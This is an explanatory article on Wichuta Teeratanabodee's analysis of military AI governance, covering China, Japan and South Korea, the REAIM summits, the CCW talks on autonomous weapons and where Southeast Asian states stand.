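# Wichuta Teeratanabodee on governing military AI in Southeast Asia and ASEAN

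## Who is Wichuta Teeratanabodee, and where is military AI discussed?

Wichuta Teeratanabodee is a researcher who wrote about governing military artificial intelligence (AI) while a Senior Analyst at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school within Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts to choosing targets. In *Military AI Governance in East Asia* (2022), Teeratanabodee defined its governance as the system of rules, standards and practices that guides how people create and apply the technology.

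That paper, dated 23 June 2022, compares China, Japan and South Korea. The other, Teeratanabodee's *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2023), dated 23 March, assesses an international meeting held in The Hague the month before. Both are short policy commentaries, and neither analyses the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the positions Southeast Asian states take at the United Nations, so any application of her argument to the region is an inference. There is some reason to make that inference, because Mei Ching Liu, who works in the same RSIS programme, still described the region's positions on autonomous weapons as unclear in December 2025, in *Southeast Asia Can’t Afford to Sit Out the “Killer Robots” Debate* (2025).

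The programme is the Military Transformations Programme, which RSIS set up in 2003 to study how disruptive technologies affect armed forces. RSIS's page *Military Transformations Programme* lists its research priorities as new kinds of weapons, competition between militaries, and governance, which includes arms control, international law and non-binding norms. Teeratanabodee's two AI papers fall under governance and are a small part of her work. She wrote *Future Conflicts* (2023), a workshop report on the war in Ukraine and its lessons for Asian armies, with her colleagues Bitzinger and Raska. RSIS published her working paper on public-private partnerships in outer space in March 2025. An author note at New Mandala, a website on Southeast Asian affairs, lists her interests as youth politics, Thai politics and social movements in Asia.

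She has since left the analyst's post. By April 2024 she was a PhD student in politics and international studies at Cambridge, according to the author note in Phattharathanasut and Teeratanabodee's *The Fourth Year of the Milk Tea Alliance* (2024), an article on online activism in Asia. A University of Cambridge page dated 2026 still lists her as a PhD student.

Teeratanabodee wrote about the Hague summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held on 15 and 16 February 2023, and also spoke there. The summit drew some 2,500 people, including representatives of 80 governments, according to Utrecht University, whose researchers co-hosted a session. The Military Transformations Programme ran two sessions, including a panel on "the AI wave in defence innovation". Teeratanabodee spoke on that panel with Michael Raska, Simona Soare, Samuel Bendett and Jean-Marc Rickli, and each speaker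 covered the development and governance of military AI in a different part of the world. Their material came from RSIS's *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), a book published two months later that originated in a conference the school held in 2021.

The same speakers then led a workshop on "trustworthy AI governance", where policymakers and national representatives discussed obstacles to governing military AI and possible solutions. RSIS's published account of both sessions names the speakers but does not record who argued what, so her own paper from the following month is the better guide to her views on the summit.

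### Three uses of military AI

"Military AI" covers systems whose failures have little in common, and a good deal of the argument over rules turns on this.

The first example is a logistics program. An army feeds it records of fuel, ammunition and spare parts, and it predicts what each unit will need next month and schedules the lorries. If the prediction is wrong, a unit runs short or a depot fills up with the wrong parts. That can be serious in wartime, and an adversary who corrupts the data could make it worse. But the mistake usually leads to a shortage that people notice and have some time to correct, and nobody comes under fire as a direct result of the program's output. Such a system needs much the same rules as any important government software: testing, security, and a named person who is responsible for it.

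A decision-support system analyses data and recommends actions to a commander, who decides. It might analyse drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images and suggest that a particular building is an enemy command post. A wartime example is Israel's "The Gospel", which Priyandita described as a target hunting system in *When Regulating AI, ASEAN Should Remain Committed to Responsible Behaviour*. An error can kill civilians, but only after a person has accepted it. Much of the danger comes from how people use the system. Officers under pressure tend to trust a recommendation that comes with a high confidence score, and they may have no practical way to check its reasoning. When recommendations come faster, officers also have less time to consider each one.

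An autonomous weapon removes that human check at the moment of attack. Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and campaigners prefer "killer robot". It is usually described as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage a target without further human intervention. States are still negotiating the exact definition. A broad one would cover the automatic guns that warships have long carried to shoot down incoming missiles, while a narrow one might cover almost nothing that any army now owns. One hard case is a South Korean sentry robot that Teeratanabodee discussed in 2022, which carries a machine gun and could reportedly act autonomously. If such a weapon mistakes a farmer for an infiltrator, no person checks the decision before it fires. It is also unclear who should answer for the death, since the commander who switched the weapon on did not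 pick the target and the engineer who trained it was not present.

The distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is less clear in practice than on paper. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target, and approves nearly all of them, still formally makes the decision, so a rule that bans only weapons with no human in the process would not cover this case.

### Treaties, declarations and confidence-building measures

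Governments that want to limit any of this can choose between instruments of very different weight.

A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. A state accepts them formally, usually by ratification or accession, and other parties can hold it legally responsible if it breaks them. In 1995, for example, states agreed to a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. But treaties bind only the states that join. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines has well over a hundred parties, yet the United States, Russia and China never joined. Treaties are also slow, and the more demanding the text, the more likely states with the most advanced weapons are to stay out.

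A political declaration is a public statement of what governments intend to do or regard as responsible conduct. Endorsing one needs no ratification, and a government that breaks its promise risks its reputation and diplomatic trouble but faces no legal penalty. Declarations are therefore much quicker to agree than treaties, and large military powers find them easier to accept. It is less clear whether they change behaviour. Supporters hope that repeated endorsement will create a norm, meaning a shared expectation that states hesitate to defy, and perhaps later a law. Sceptics reply that governments can easily abandon promises that took so little to make.

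A confidence-building measure lowers the risk that one state will misread what another is doing. Typical examples are hotlines, exchanges of information and advance notice of exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least three weeks ahead, so that a neighbour who saw troops moving would know it was an exercise. The act did not require states to give up any weapons. For military AI, a comparable step might be to tell neighbours before testing uncrewed vessels near a disputed boundary.

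These categories overlap. "Treaty" and "political declaration" describe a text's legal force, while "confidence-building measure" describes its purpose, and either kind of document can contain such measures. The Helsinki text was politically but not legally binding.

### Four places where states discuss it

**The CCW talks.** The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Each of its protocols covers one type of weapon, and one of them bans blinding lasers. In 2016 its member states created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva. States outside the convention can attend as observers, as can the Red Cross and campaign groups. The group discusses only LAWS, which excludes AI tools for planning logistics and most decision-support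 systems. Its reports are not binding. A new protocol would bind the states that accepted it, and of the four settings, only this one has an existing treaty to which states could attach such a rule. But the group works by consensus, so one government can hold up the rest. Governments can turn instead to the UN General Assembly, which can pass a resolution by majority vote, though its resolutions on weapons are recommendations.

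The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits in 2023. Manoj Harjani of the Military Transformations Programme explained in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) that they aimed to widen the conversation beyond the narrower Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. REAIM covers military AI of every kind. The summit at The Hague discussed technical basics, under the heading of "myth-busting", as well as responsible use in the field and which rules exist or are missing. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside governments, and HCSS, a Dutch think tank, advertised industry pitches and a student track in addition to the ministerial segment. South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. Each summit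 offers governments a document to endorse that is not legally binding. Before the Seoul summit, the organisers held regional consultations, with the Asian one in Singapore. The Netherlands also set up a global commission of experts to help develop norms.

The United States launched its **Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy** at the REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. It is separate from REAIM's own statement, though the shared setting makes the two easy to confuse. The US government drafted the declaration, revised it later that year after consulting other governments, and convenes the states that endorse it. Like REAIM, it applies to military AI in general, but it is more specific about what a defence ministry should do: review new systems for compliance with international law, train the people who use them, test them throughout their working life,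 and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither is binding. States that endorse the declaration commit to one fixed text, while states negotiate a new REAIM text at each summit.

The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), founded in 2006, is ASEAN's main body for defence cooperation. The member state that chairs ASEAN each year also convenes the defence ministers. A wider format, ADMM-Plus, adds eight outside powers, including the United States, China, Japan and South Korea. The ministers' regular business includes maritime security, disaster relief and counter-terrorism. AI is a newer topic. At a retreat in Penang in February 2025, the ministers adopted a joint statement on AI, which Muhammad Faizal discussed in *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* (2025). The ministers' statements are political commitments and create no legal duties.

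ASEAN has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Its charter, in force since 2008, bases decisions on consultation and consensus, and members do not normally vote. In practice, officials ask for each other's views beforehand and adjust the text until no member objects. A government with little interest in a proposal can let it pass, but every member has a veto, so the most reluctant government tends to determine how ambitious an agreement is. When members cannot agree, the charter lets the leaders' summit choose another way to decide, but the leaders also work by consensus.

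ASEAN members' reluctance to interfere in one another's internal affairs also has this effect. RSIS's Harjani expected it to cause trouble for something as technical as legal reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would break international law. Each government would carry out the review inside its own defence ministry, on weapons it may not wish to discuss. Its neighbours would be reluctant to ask about the outcome.

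## What does Teeratanabodee say is missing from the rules on military AI?

In a 2022 paper, Teeratanabodee argued that China, Japan and South Korea were bringing AI into their armed forces while writing AI rules almost entirely for civilian use. In a 2023 paper, she argued that the text governments agreed to at the first REAIM summit contained too little that anyone could act on or check.

### China, Japan and South Korea in 2022

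China had the largest ambitions. Its government wanted to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030, and the People's Liberation Army was pursuing "intelligentisation", its term for the next stage of military modernisation. But the bodies Teeratanabodee named as writing China's AI rules were civilian (the internet regulator, a state research academy for communications technology, and the Ministry of Science and Technology, which issued six ethical requirements in October 2021). The exception was a position paper on military AI that China submitted to the CCW in December 2021. She read it as China's first step towards regulating military AI and as a bid for influence over global standards. The second reading is safer, because the paper was written for diplomats in Geneva and does not bind Chinese commanders, and she called it only a foundation.

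In Japan, the defence ministry's procurement agency was reportedly working with Hitachi on a system to compare data from ships and satellites and identify suspicious vessels in Japanese waters. The rules lagged well behind. The defence ministry launched its first AI strategy only in July 2024, which supports Teeratanabodee's point. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published its first complete report on AI governance in January 2022 and left out defence and national security, though this proves little by itself because a trade ministry does not run the armed forces. She did like that members of the public, companies, academics and lawyers had helped to write the trade ministry's report.

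South Korea is her best example because it had already deployed armed sentry robots. It had been developing them since 2006 and had installed several along the demilitarised zone facing North Korea. In 2021 it announced rail-mounted robots to search the same border for suspicious movement, and the army planned to begin testing AI-powered drones by 2024. Yet the national AI Ethics Principles of 2019, which cover seven subjects from transparency to privacy, did not mention the military. A robot's reported ability to act alone does not show that the army lets it fire alone, but a government that owns such a robot needs a rule on whether it may.

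Teeratanabodee gave two reasons for closing the gap. The first was safety. A fully autonomous weapon that fires indiscriminately could kill civilians, so governments have to decide what role humans keep, how much autonomy to allow and how accurate a system must be. The second was strategic advantage. A state that develops rules early can help set the standards and leaves adversaries fewer policy gaps to exploit. For China, this meant getting its values and concerns recognised in a field where the United States and western Europe are prominent. She thought Japan and South Korea would be better prepared for joint defence projects with like-minded countries if they could show that their systems were ethical and reliable.

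She treated these reasons as compatible, and for Japan and South Korea they probably are. But they can conflict, because a government worried about civilians has to accept limits on its own weapons, while one that wants an advantage would prefer limits that mainly restrict its rivals.

### What the three governments did next

Japan has come closest to doing what she asked. On 6 June 2025 its defence minister announced guidelines on responsible AI in the research and development of defence equipment, and linked the wider use of AI to new ways of fighting and a rapidly shrinking population (Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025). According to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, officials review projects for risk, legality and technical soundness, and the ministry will not permit research on weapons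 that select and engage targets without human intervention.

The Japanese approach has weaknesses. The Japan Times pointed out that ministry officials do the screening themselves, which makes objectivity hard to guarantee, and that they depend on how much companies disclose about proprietary data. The ministry's English summary, *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025), also describes guidance for research and development, which doesn't cover how troops use a finished system. The ministry is also in a hurry, as *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (Jiji Press, 2026) shows. In September 2026 it concluded from the fighting between the US-Israeli side and Iran that Japan's forces must not fall behind the speed of American decision-making. It plans to reflect this in a revision of three national security documents by the end of the year.

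South Korea has been most active abroad. Besides its role in REAIM, it co-sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, as Harjani and Liu noted in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). This diplomacy doesn't regulate the sentry robots on South Korea's own border, but it fits the argument from strategic advantage rather well, because a country that convenes the talks has unusual influence over what they produce.

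China endorsed the 2023 REAIM text but neither of the two that followed. It launched its own Global Initiative for AI Governance in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) interpreted this as a preference for UN-led frameworks over agreements China sees as Western-dominated. Teeratanabodee was right that China wanted a role in setting standards, but it has mostly pursued that aim outside REAIM.

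### Three criticisms of the Call to Action

The Hague summit ended with the Call to Action, a 25-point document. The first 16 points come before the heading "Our call to action", and in most of them the endorsing governments "recognise", "stress" or "note" something. Teeratanabodee thought the effort deserved recognition, but made three criticisms, which she wrote were meant to help the next summit do better.

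The document from REAIM (2023) had no concrete plans. In its only sentence on national rules, governments invited states to develop "frameworks, strategies and principles", without setting a deadline or requiring them to report back. Teeratanabodee doubted that an invitation was enough given the urgency. South Korea was already preparing a second summit, so governments could have set themselves tasks for it. She proposed that states that had helped draft the document or supported it should each draw up a roadmap towards responsible military AI for their country or region. The second summit would then follow up on each state's progress.

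Suppose a government had promised in 2023 to create a procedure for legal reviews of AI weapons within eighteen months. In Seoul, other governments could have asked whether the procedure existed, and a government that had done nothing would have had to explain itself to them. However, Teeratanabodee did not specify who would judge the roadmaps or what would count as an adequate one. A state with an excellent plan could also pass such a check even if its soldiers were careless.

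She also complained that the document treated military AI as a single thing. She argued that rules for killer robots are likely to differ from rules for logistics software, and that they should. This is slightly unfair to the drafters, who did recognise a need to assess the risks of "various types" of application in different military contexts, though no point in the text applies only to one kind of system. She proposed that the next summit outline scenarios in which armed forces might use AI, and rate each for its autonomy, contentiousness and possible effects on civilians and wider society.

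She also objected that companies and civil society groups had no part in drafting the text, even though speakers at the summit kept stressing the importance of involving everyone concerned. She wanted them included next time. Developers know which safeguards are technically feasible, and non-governmental organisations may notice human rights problems that officials miss. She did not discuss the commercial interest that a company selling targeting software has in loose rules. An organiser who took her advice would need to decide whether such firms advise on the wording or help to approve it.

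Teeratanabodee does not appear to have published on military AI since. RSIS's publication list for her old programme includes later work by her on space, but nothing on the summits that followed. In RSIS's *Public-Private Partnerships for Outer Space* (2024), she again found regulation lagging behind technology and raised the possibility of hefty fines. Governments license space companies and can penalise them, but no one has that power over the governments at a REAIM summit, which may be why her proposal there relied on tracking and publicity.

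### Sorting a logistics planner, a targeting aid and an autonomous weapon

Teeratanabodee did not rate any systems herself. Applied to the three kinds of system already described, her criteria give roughly this result:

| System | Autonomy | Contentiousness | Effect on civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics planner | High, if it orders parts without approval | Low | Usually small and indirect |
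| Decision-support system that recommends targets | Low on paper, since a commander decides | High | Severe, if the commander accepts a wrong target |
| Autonomous weapon | High, since it selects and engages targets itself | Very high | Severe and immediate |

The autonomy column alone is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. A logistics planner may run for weeks without anyone approving its orders and do little harm, while a targeting aid that cannot fire anything can contribute to the destruction of an apartment block. Warships' automatic guns are also highly autonomous, but they endanger few civilians over open sea. A rule that became stricter as autonomy rose would therefore restrict the logistics planner and permit the targeting aid.

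Reading across the rows gives more sensible rules. The ordinary rules for government software are enough for the logistics planner. For the targeting aid, an army would also need to train officers in its weaknesses, give them enough time to examine a recommendation and record who approved it. The autonomous weapon needs limits on where, when and against what a commander may activate it, and some uses may have to be banned.

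Contentiousness fits poorly with the other criteria because it measures disagreement rather than harm. It can help negotiators find subjects on which they could agree, but a lack of controversy doesn't show that a system is safe. Rating scenarios, as Teeratanabodee advises, is better than rating products because the same image-recognition software might count lorries in an army's own depot one week and pick out lorries to bomb the next.

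### The Seoul and A Coruña texts

Governments had two chances to act on these suggestions. The Blueprint for Action, the text from REAIM (2024), was more specific than its predecessor. It stated that humans remain accountable for the effects of military AI and should keep control over decisions on nuclear weapons, and that states should develop effective legal reviews. It made little progress on plans, however, and included no roadmaps for anyone to check. Governments stressed "the importance of establishing national strategies" but committed only to further discussion, dialogue and cooperation on capacity-building.

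Harjani was more critical. Writing for RSIS in January 2025, he called the Blueprint a step forward but said it would not advance governance unless countries committed resources to it. It contained no guidance on implementation and had no institution to support it. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal reviews of new weapons, but the protocol does not define how states should carry them out, and only a few countries have the capacity to do so. AI is harder to review than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology.

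He suggested working groups, each led by one of the five co-hosts, and more money for the global commission of experts. He also wanted organisers to consider making the regional consultations permanent. These proposals address a gap in Teeratanabodee's plan. Following up on progress helps when a government is able to act and is delaying, but a defence ministry with no qualified lawyers or engineers would report the same failure at every summit.

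The third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, produced Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), which sets tasks that are easier to check. It calls for legal reviews, audit trails, incident reporting and training before operational use. It also encourages each state to name a responsible official, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", and an outsider could find out whether a country had done so. But it sets no deadlines and does not ask states to report back at a later summit. Many of its requests are also soft, and it asks states only to "consider" risk assessments and to build confidence "on a voluntary basis". It moves towards Teeratanabodee's first remedy but lacks the part that would have made plans trackable.

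Governments came a little closer to following her advice on telling systems apart. In Seoul they listed five uses that might deserve particular attention: AI-enabled weapons, decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. The list leaves out logistics, so it roughly sorts uses by impact. In A Coruña they added a principle that decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it, and asked for testing in proportion to a system's risks and benefits. But most of the sorting remained to be done three years after she proposed it, and the A Coruña text still calls on states to develop "shared understandings" of what AI does across military applications.

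The consultations before Seoul mainly brought more governments into the drafting. The Asian meeting in February 2024, which RSIS co-organised with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva, brought together defence and foreign affairs officials from 15 countries, according to the school's *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024). Outside experts could contribute through the global commission, which reported in September 2025. But RSIS's Harjani and Liu found only two of its five core recommendations in the 2026 text. Governments left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a central network of experts, and a permanent forum for dialogue, which would have given states a regular place to check one another's progress. The text presents companies chiefly as an audience that governments should make aware of REAIM's principles and invite to work on design problems.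 States call REAIM "State-led" in the same document, and this evidence supports that description.

### Does a more concrete text lose signatures?

States with the most advanced weapons tend to stay out of demanding treaties, and they might also have rejected the checkable text that Teeratanabodee wanted. She accepted that agreement is hard to reach in any international forum, but did not weigh this risk. The endorsement figures are a rough test of it.

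| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | More than 50 or more than 60, depending on the source | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at the close, 45 on a later list | No | No |

For the first row, Teeratanabodee and her former colleagues give more than 50 endorsers in 2023, while the Dutch minister Hoekstra (2023) gave more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. Courthouse News reported that twenty attending nations had not signed by the final day, which is consistent with his figure and an attendance of about 80. If his figure is right, roughly three quarters of the governments present endorsed the first text. Just under two thirds endorsed the second and about 40 per cent the third. Counting all 45 names in Spain's Ministry of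 Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) raises the last share to about half, if all the late endorsers attended.

So support fell as the texts became more detailed, and there is some testimony that the added detail was the cause. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026). In the same report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear being held back while their adversaries are not.

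Tension between the United States and Europe had also made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement, delegates told reporters. RSIS's Harjani and Liu added that the summit had been delayed from late 2025 and had lost momentum. They rejected another explanation, that the General Assembly had become a rival venue, because the summit's founders, the Netherlands and South Korea, had sponsored the resolutions there. That sponsorship shows the founders did not intend a rivalry, but other governments may still have seen a reason to choose between the two venues.

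The content of the texts also only partly supports the objection. The nuclear clause was the politically hardest part of the Blueprint, and the 2026 text has no equivalent, so governments were asking less of one another on that point when support fell. China declined to endorse the Blueprint in September 2024, but two months later in Lima its leader agreed with the American president that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. China could evidently accept that principle, at least in a public statement with the United States, so the forum was more likely the obstacle than the nuclear clause.

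The objection is probably right in part, since Afina saw the reluctance firsthand. But three summits are too few to tell how much of the fall came from the wording and how much from a bad year in diplomacy.

The objection applies less to her roadmap proposal than to a stricter common text. Each government would write its own commitments, much as states set their own targets under the Paris climate agreement, so a cautious one could promise little and still take part. As a result, some roadmaps would contain almost no commitments. The proposal also depends on a later summit to check the roadmaps, and the meeting in A Coruña ended without any indication that there would be a fourth.

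## Where do Southeast Asian states stand in the global talks?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons, unlike the REAIM summits, have a timetable. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told its Group of Governmental Experts to meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Only four Southeast Asian states are parties to the convention. Teeratanabodee found governments in East Asia acquiring military AI faster than they wrote rules for it. Much of Southeast Asia is at an earlier stage, since several governments there own or want weapons that a global rule might cover but have not made clear what rule they want.

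### A definition that could cover weapons already in service

In May 2025 the GGE's working definition of LAWS covered "an integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could choose and attack a target without a human user intervening in either task. The definition did not mention AI or the weapon's age, so older weapons and weapons without AI could count. Liu pointed out that some weapons already in the region's arsenals may be able to do both tasks alone.

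Vietnamese frigates, for example, carry the Palma, an automatic gun for use against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, a sailor switches such a gun on but does not choose its targets. Liu thought the definition might also cover devices that protect tanks from missiles, and loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving at a target. Indonesia and Malaysia have both taken an interest in these drones.

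The GGE's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, counted the treatment of existing defensive systems among the controversial points, in remarks reproduced in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. Their treatment depended largely on the word "lethal". Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reported that states opposed to the word had softened by September 2025, probably because a proposed reading covered injuries and damage to objects as well as deaths. On that reading, a gun that destroys missiles is lethal. States also disagreed over whether a system had to "identify" its target as well as select and engage it. By December, the chair's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included all three actions.

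On 4 September 2026 the group agreed on a new version. A system must now be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", again without intervention by its operator. The group left out cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack decide the specific target and timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

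The new wording probably helps owners of loitering munitions. A munition that a Malaysian operator sent against a particular truck at a particular moment would fall outside the definition, while the same drone sent to circle a road and pick its own truck would probably fall inside. The Palma is harder to classify. Shooting down a missile kills no one, but a gun that can hit a missile may also be able to hit a crewed aircraft, and the definition depends on what a system can do. Vietnam has a practical interest in clarifying this, but it is not a party to the convention.

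The legal scholar Aurel Sari raised a further difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The agreed text requires only that weapons and components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under a literal reading, a coastal radar or analytical software could become part of an autonomous weapon because it can send data to one. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. Sari could not tell whether the drafters intended this. The GGE's chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

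### What states decided in Geneva in 2026

The definition was part of a report that the GGE adopted by consensus, with nearly 130 countries agreeing to the text, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The report sets out "elements" for a future agreement, under which responsibility stays with people. States should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

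That is a fair amount for a group that works by consensus, and Sari called it a significant diplomatic breakthrough. But it contains little new law. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that states had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but is not in the final text.

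By then, 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Of these, 70 were among the convention's 128 parties. The organisation does research for the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, so it has a stake in the total, but it based the count on governments' statements.

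The CCW review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a middle proposal for a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

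Løvold described how that proposal was weakened over the last night. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and then just an instrument. In the draft at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" it and include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But the Associated Press also reported, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), that advocacy groups blamed mainly Russia, and that Russia and the United States both want fewer limits on developing such weapons.

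The GGE will write an instrument by 2028 without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. It will then recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a protocol, and that recommendation also requires consensus. The new mandate is a small step forward from the previous one, which only allowed the group to draft elements of an instrument. The group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.

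States could get around the consensus rule by using Article 8 of the convention. Any party can formally propose a new protocol under that article, and if a majority of parties (at least 65) agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). This would matter a good deal to Southeast Asia because Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam could take part without first joining the convention. The 70 parties willing to negotiate would be enough to meet the threshold, but some may hesitate to support a conference that Russia and the United States could ignore.

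### Six governments compared

Liu's finding that the region's positions remain unclear is based on a count of four states: Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines and Singapore. Liu's summary gives four as the number of states that participate in the GGE, but according to the body of the article, these four are the parties to the convention. Thailand also attends the GGE as an observer, so it can speak but has no part in the group's decisions.

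| State | Party to the CCW? | Does it want a binding treaty? | What human control does it ask for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Yes | Yes, as a new CCW protocol | "Meaningful human control" throughout a weapon's life |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2023 | It has not called for one | Developers and users answer for outcomes, with no set level of control |
| Thailand | No, observer | It supports negotiating an instrument | Unclear |
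| Vietnam | No, signed but not ratified | Unclear | Unclear |
| Indonesia | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Malaysia | No | Unclear | Unclear |

The Philippines has the most definite position. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons, and Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises the answers. The Philippines wanted a treaty that was "robust and fool proof". It would ban weapons that cannot operate under meaningful human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulate the rest, including their training data, so that they do not repeat social bias. The Philippines has also served as a "Friend of the Chair", one of a few states that consult other delegations and help the chair build agreement.

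In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in which 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate. The Philippines did not join them, which is odd given the position its government has put in writing. Liu suggested that the government may have disliked the wording or that its diplomats had too little time to consult Manila. These are sensible guesses, and the country's absence from the statement is only weak evidence against its written position.

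Singapore speaks often in the talks but is cautious about what it commits to. It was the only Southeast Asian country that Automated Decision Research named among the most frequent speakers at the GGE's March 2026 session, and Liu reported that Austria and others had praised its contributions for their practical examples. Singapore told the UN in 2024 that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and put limits on the others. Many governments that oppose a treaty would accept this, because a weapon that cannot be used lawfully is already illegal to use. In September 2025, Singapore joined Australia, Britain, Canada and others in a statement about next steps that did not call for negotiations.

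Singapore's position leaves room for a treaty later. In *Disarmament*, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it hopes states will agree on the elements of an instrument, and commits the country to the "codification and progressive development" of the law of armed conflict. The GGE's new task is close to this position, since the group must consider whether humanitarian law needs codifying and developing but must leave the question of binding force for later. Of the six governments, Singapore's probably had the least reason to be disappointed by the November outcome.

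Thailand said little at the September 2025 session but supported the call for negotiations. Liu noted that the session took place during a border conflict with Cambodia in which armed drones caused damage. The conflict may well explain Thailand's interest, but this is Liu's interpretation, and Thailand did not give it as a reason.

There is less evidence of where Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam stand. The 2024 overview has no entry for any of them, or for Thailand. All six countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members submitted a paper to the review conference urging work on a binding instrument. But Singapore is also a member, so membership cannot show what a government would accept in a negotiation.

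General Assembly votes give only limited evidence of where Southeast Asian governments stand. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, an article in the same newsletter as Løvold's, lists 27 co-sponsors of the Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and the Philippines is the only one from Southeast Asia. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution urging CCW parties to move to negotiations. The five opponents were Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, so no Southeast Asian government voted against it. Because the majority was so large, a vote in favour is little evidence of how hard a government would push for a treaty or which weapons it would give up.

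### Why most of the region stays quiet

Governments have rarely explained their silence, so the explanations come from outsiders. Liu mentioned that joining the CCW is slow and usually requires new legislation. That could explain why a state is not a party, but it doesn't explain absence from the talks, since non-parties can attend as observers, as Thailand does.

Lack of expertise is a more general explanation. NISEA (2021), a regional peace group, consulted government representatives and found that few understood the technology behind autonomous weapons or the dangers of using them. Much of Asia had not settled on a national position then. Liu reached a similar conclusion about Southeast Asia four years later, which suggests that the lack of expertise has lasted, although officials may have learned a good deal since 2021 without announcing a policy.

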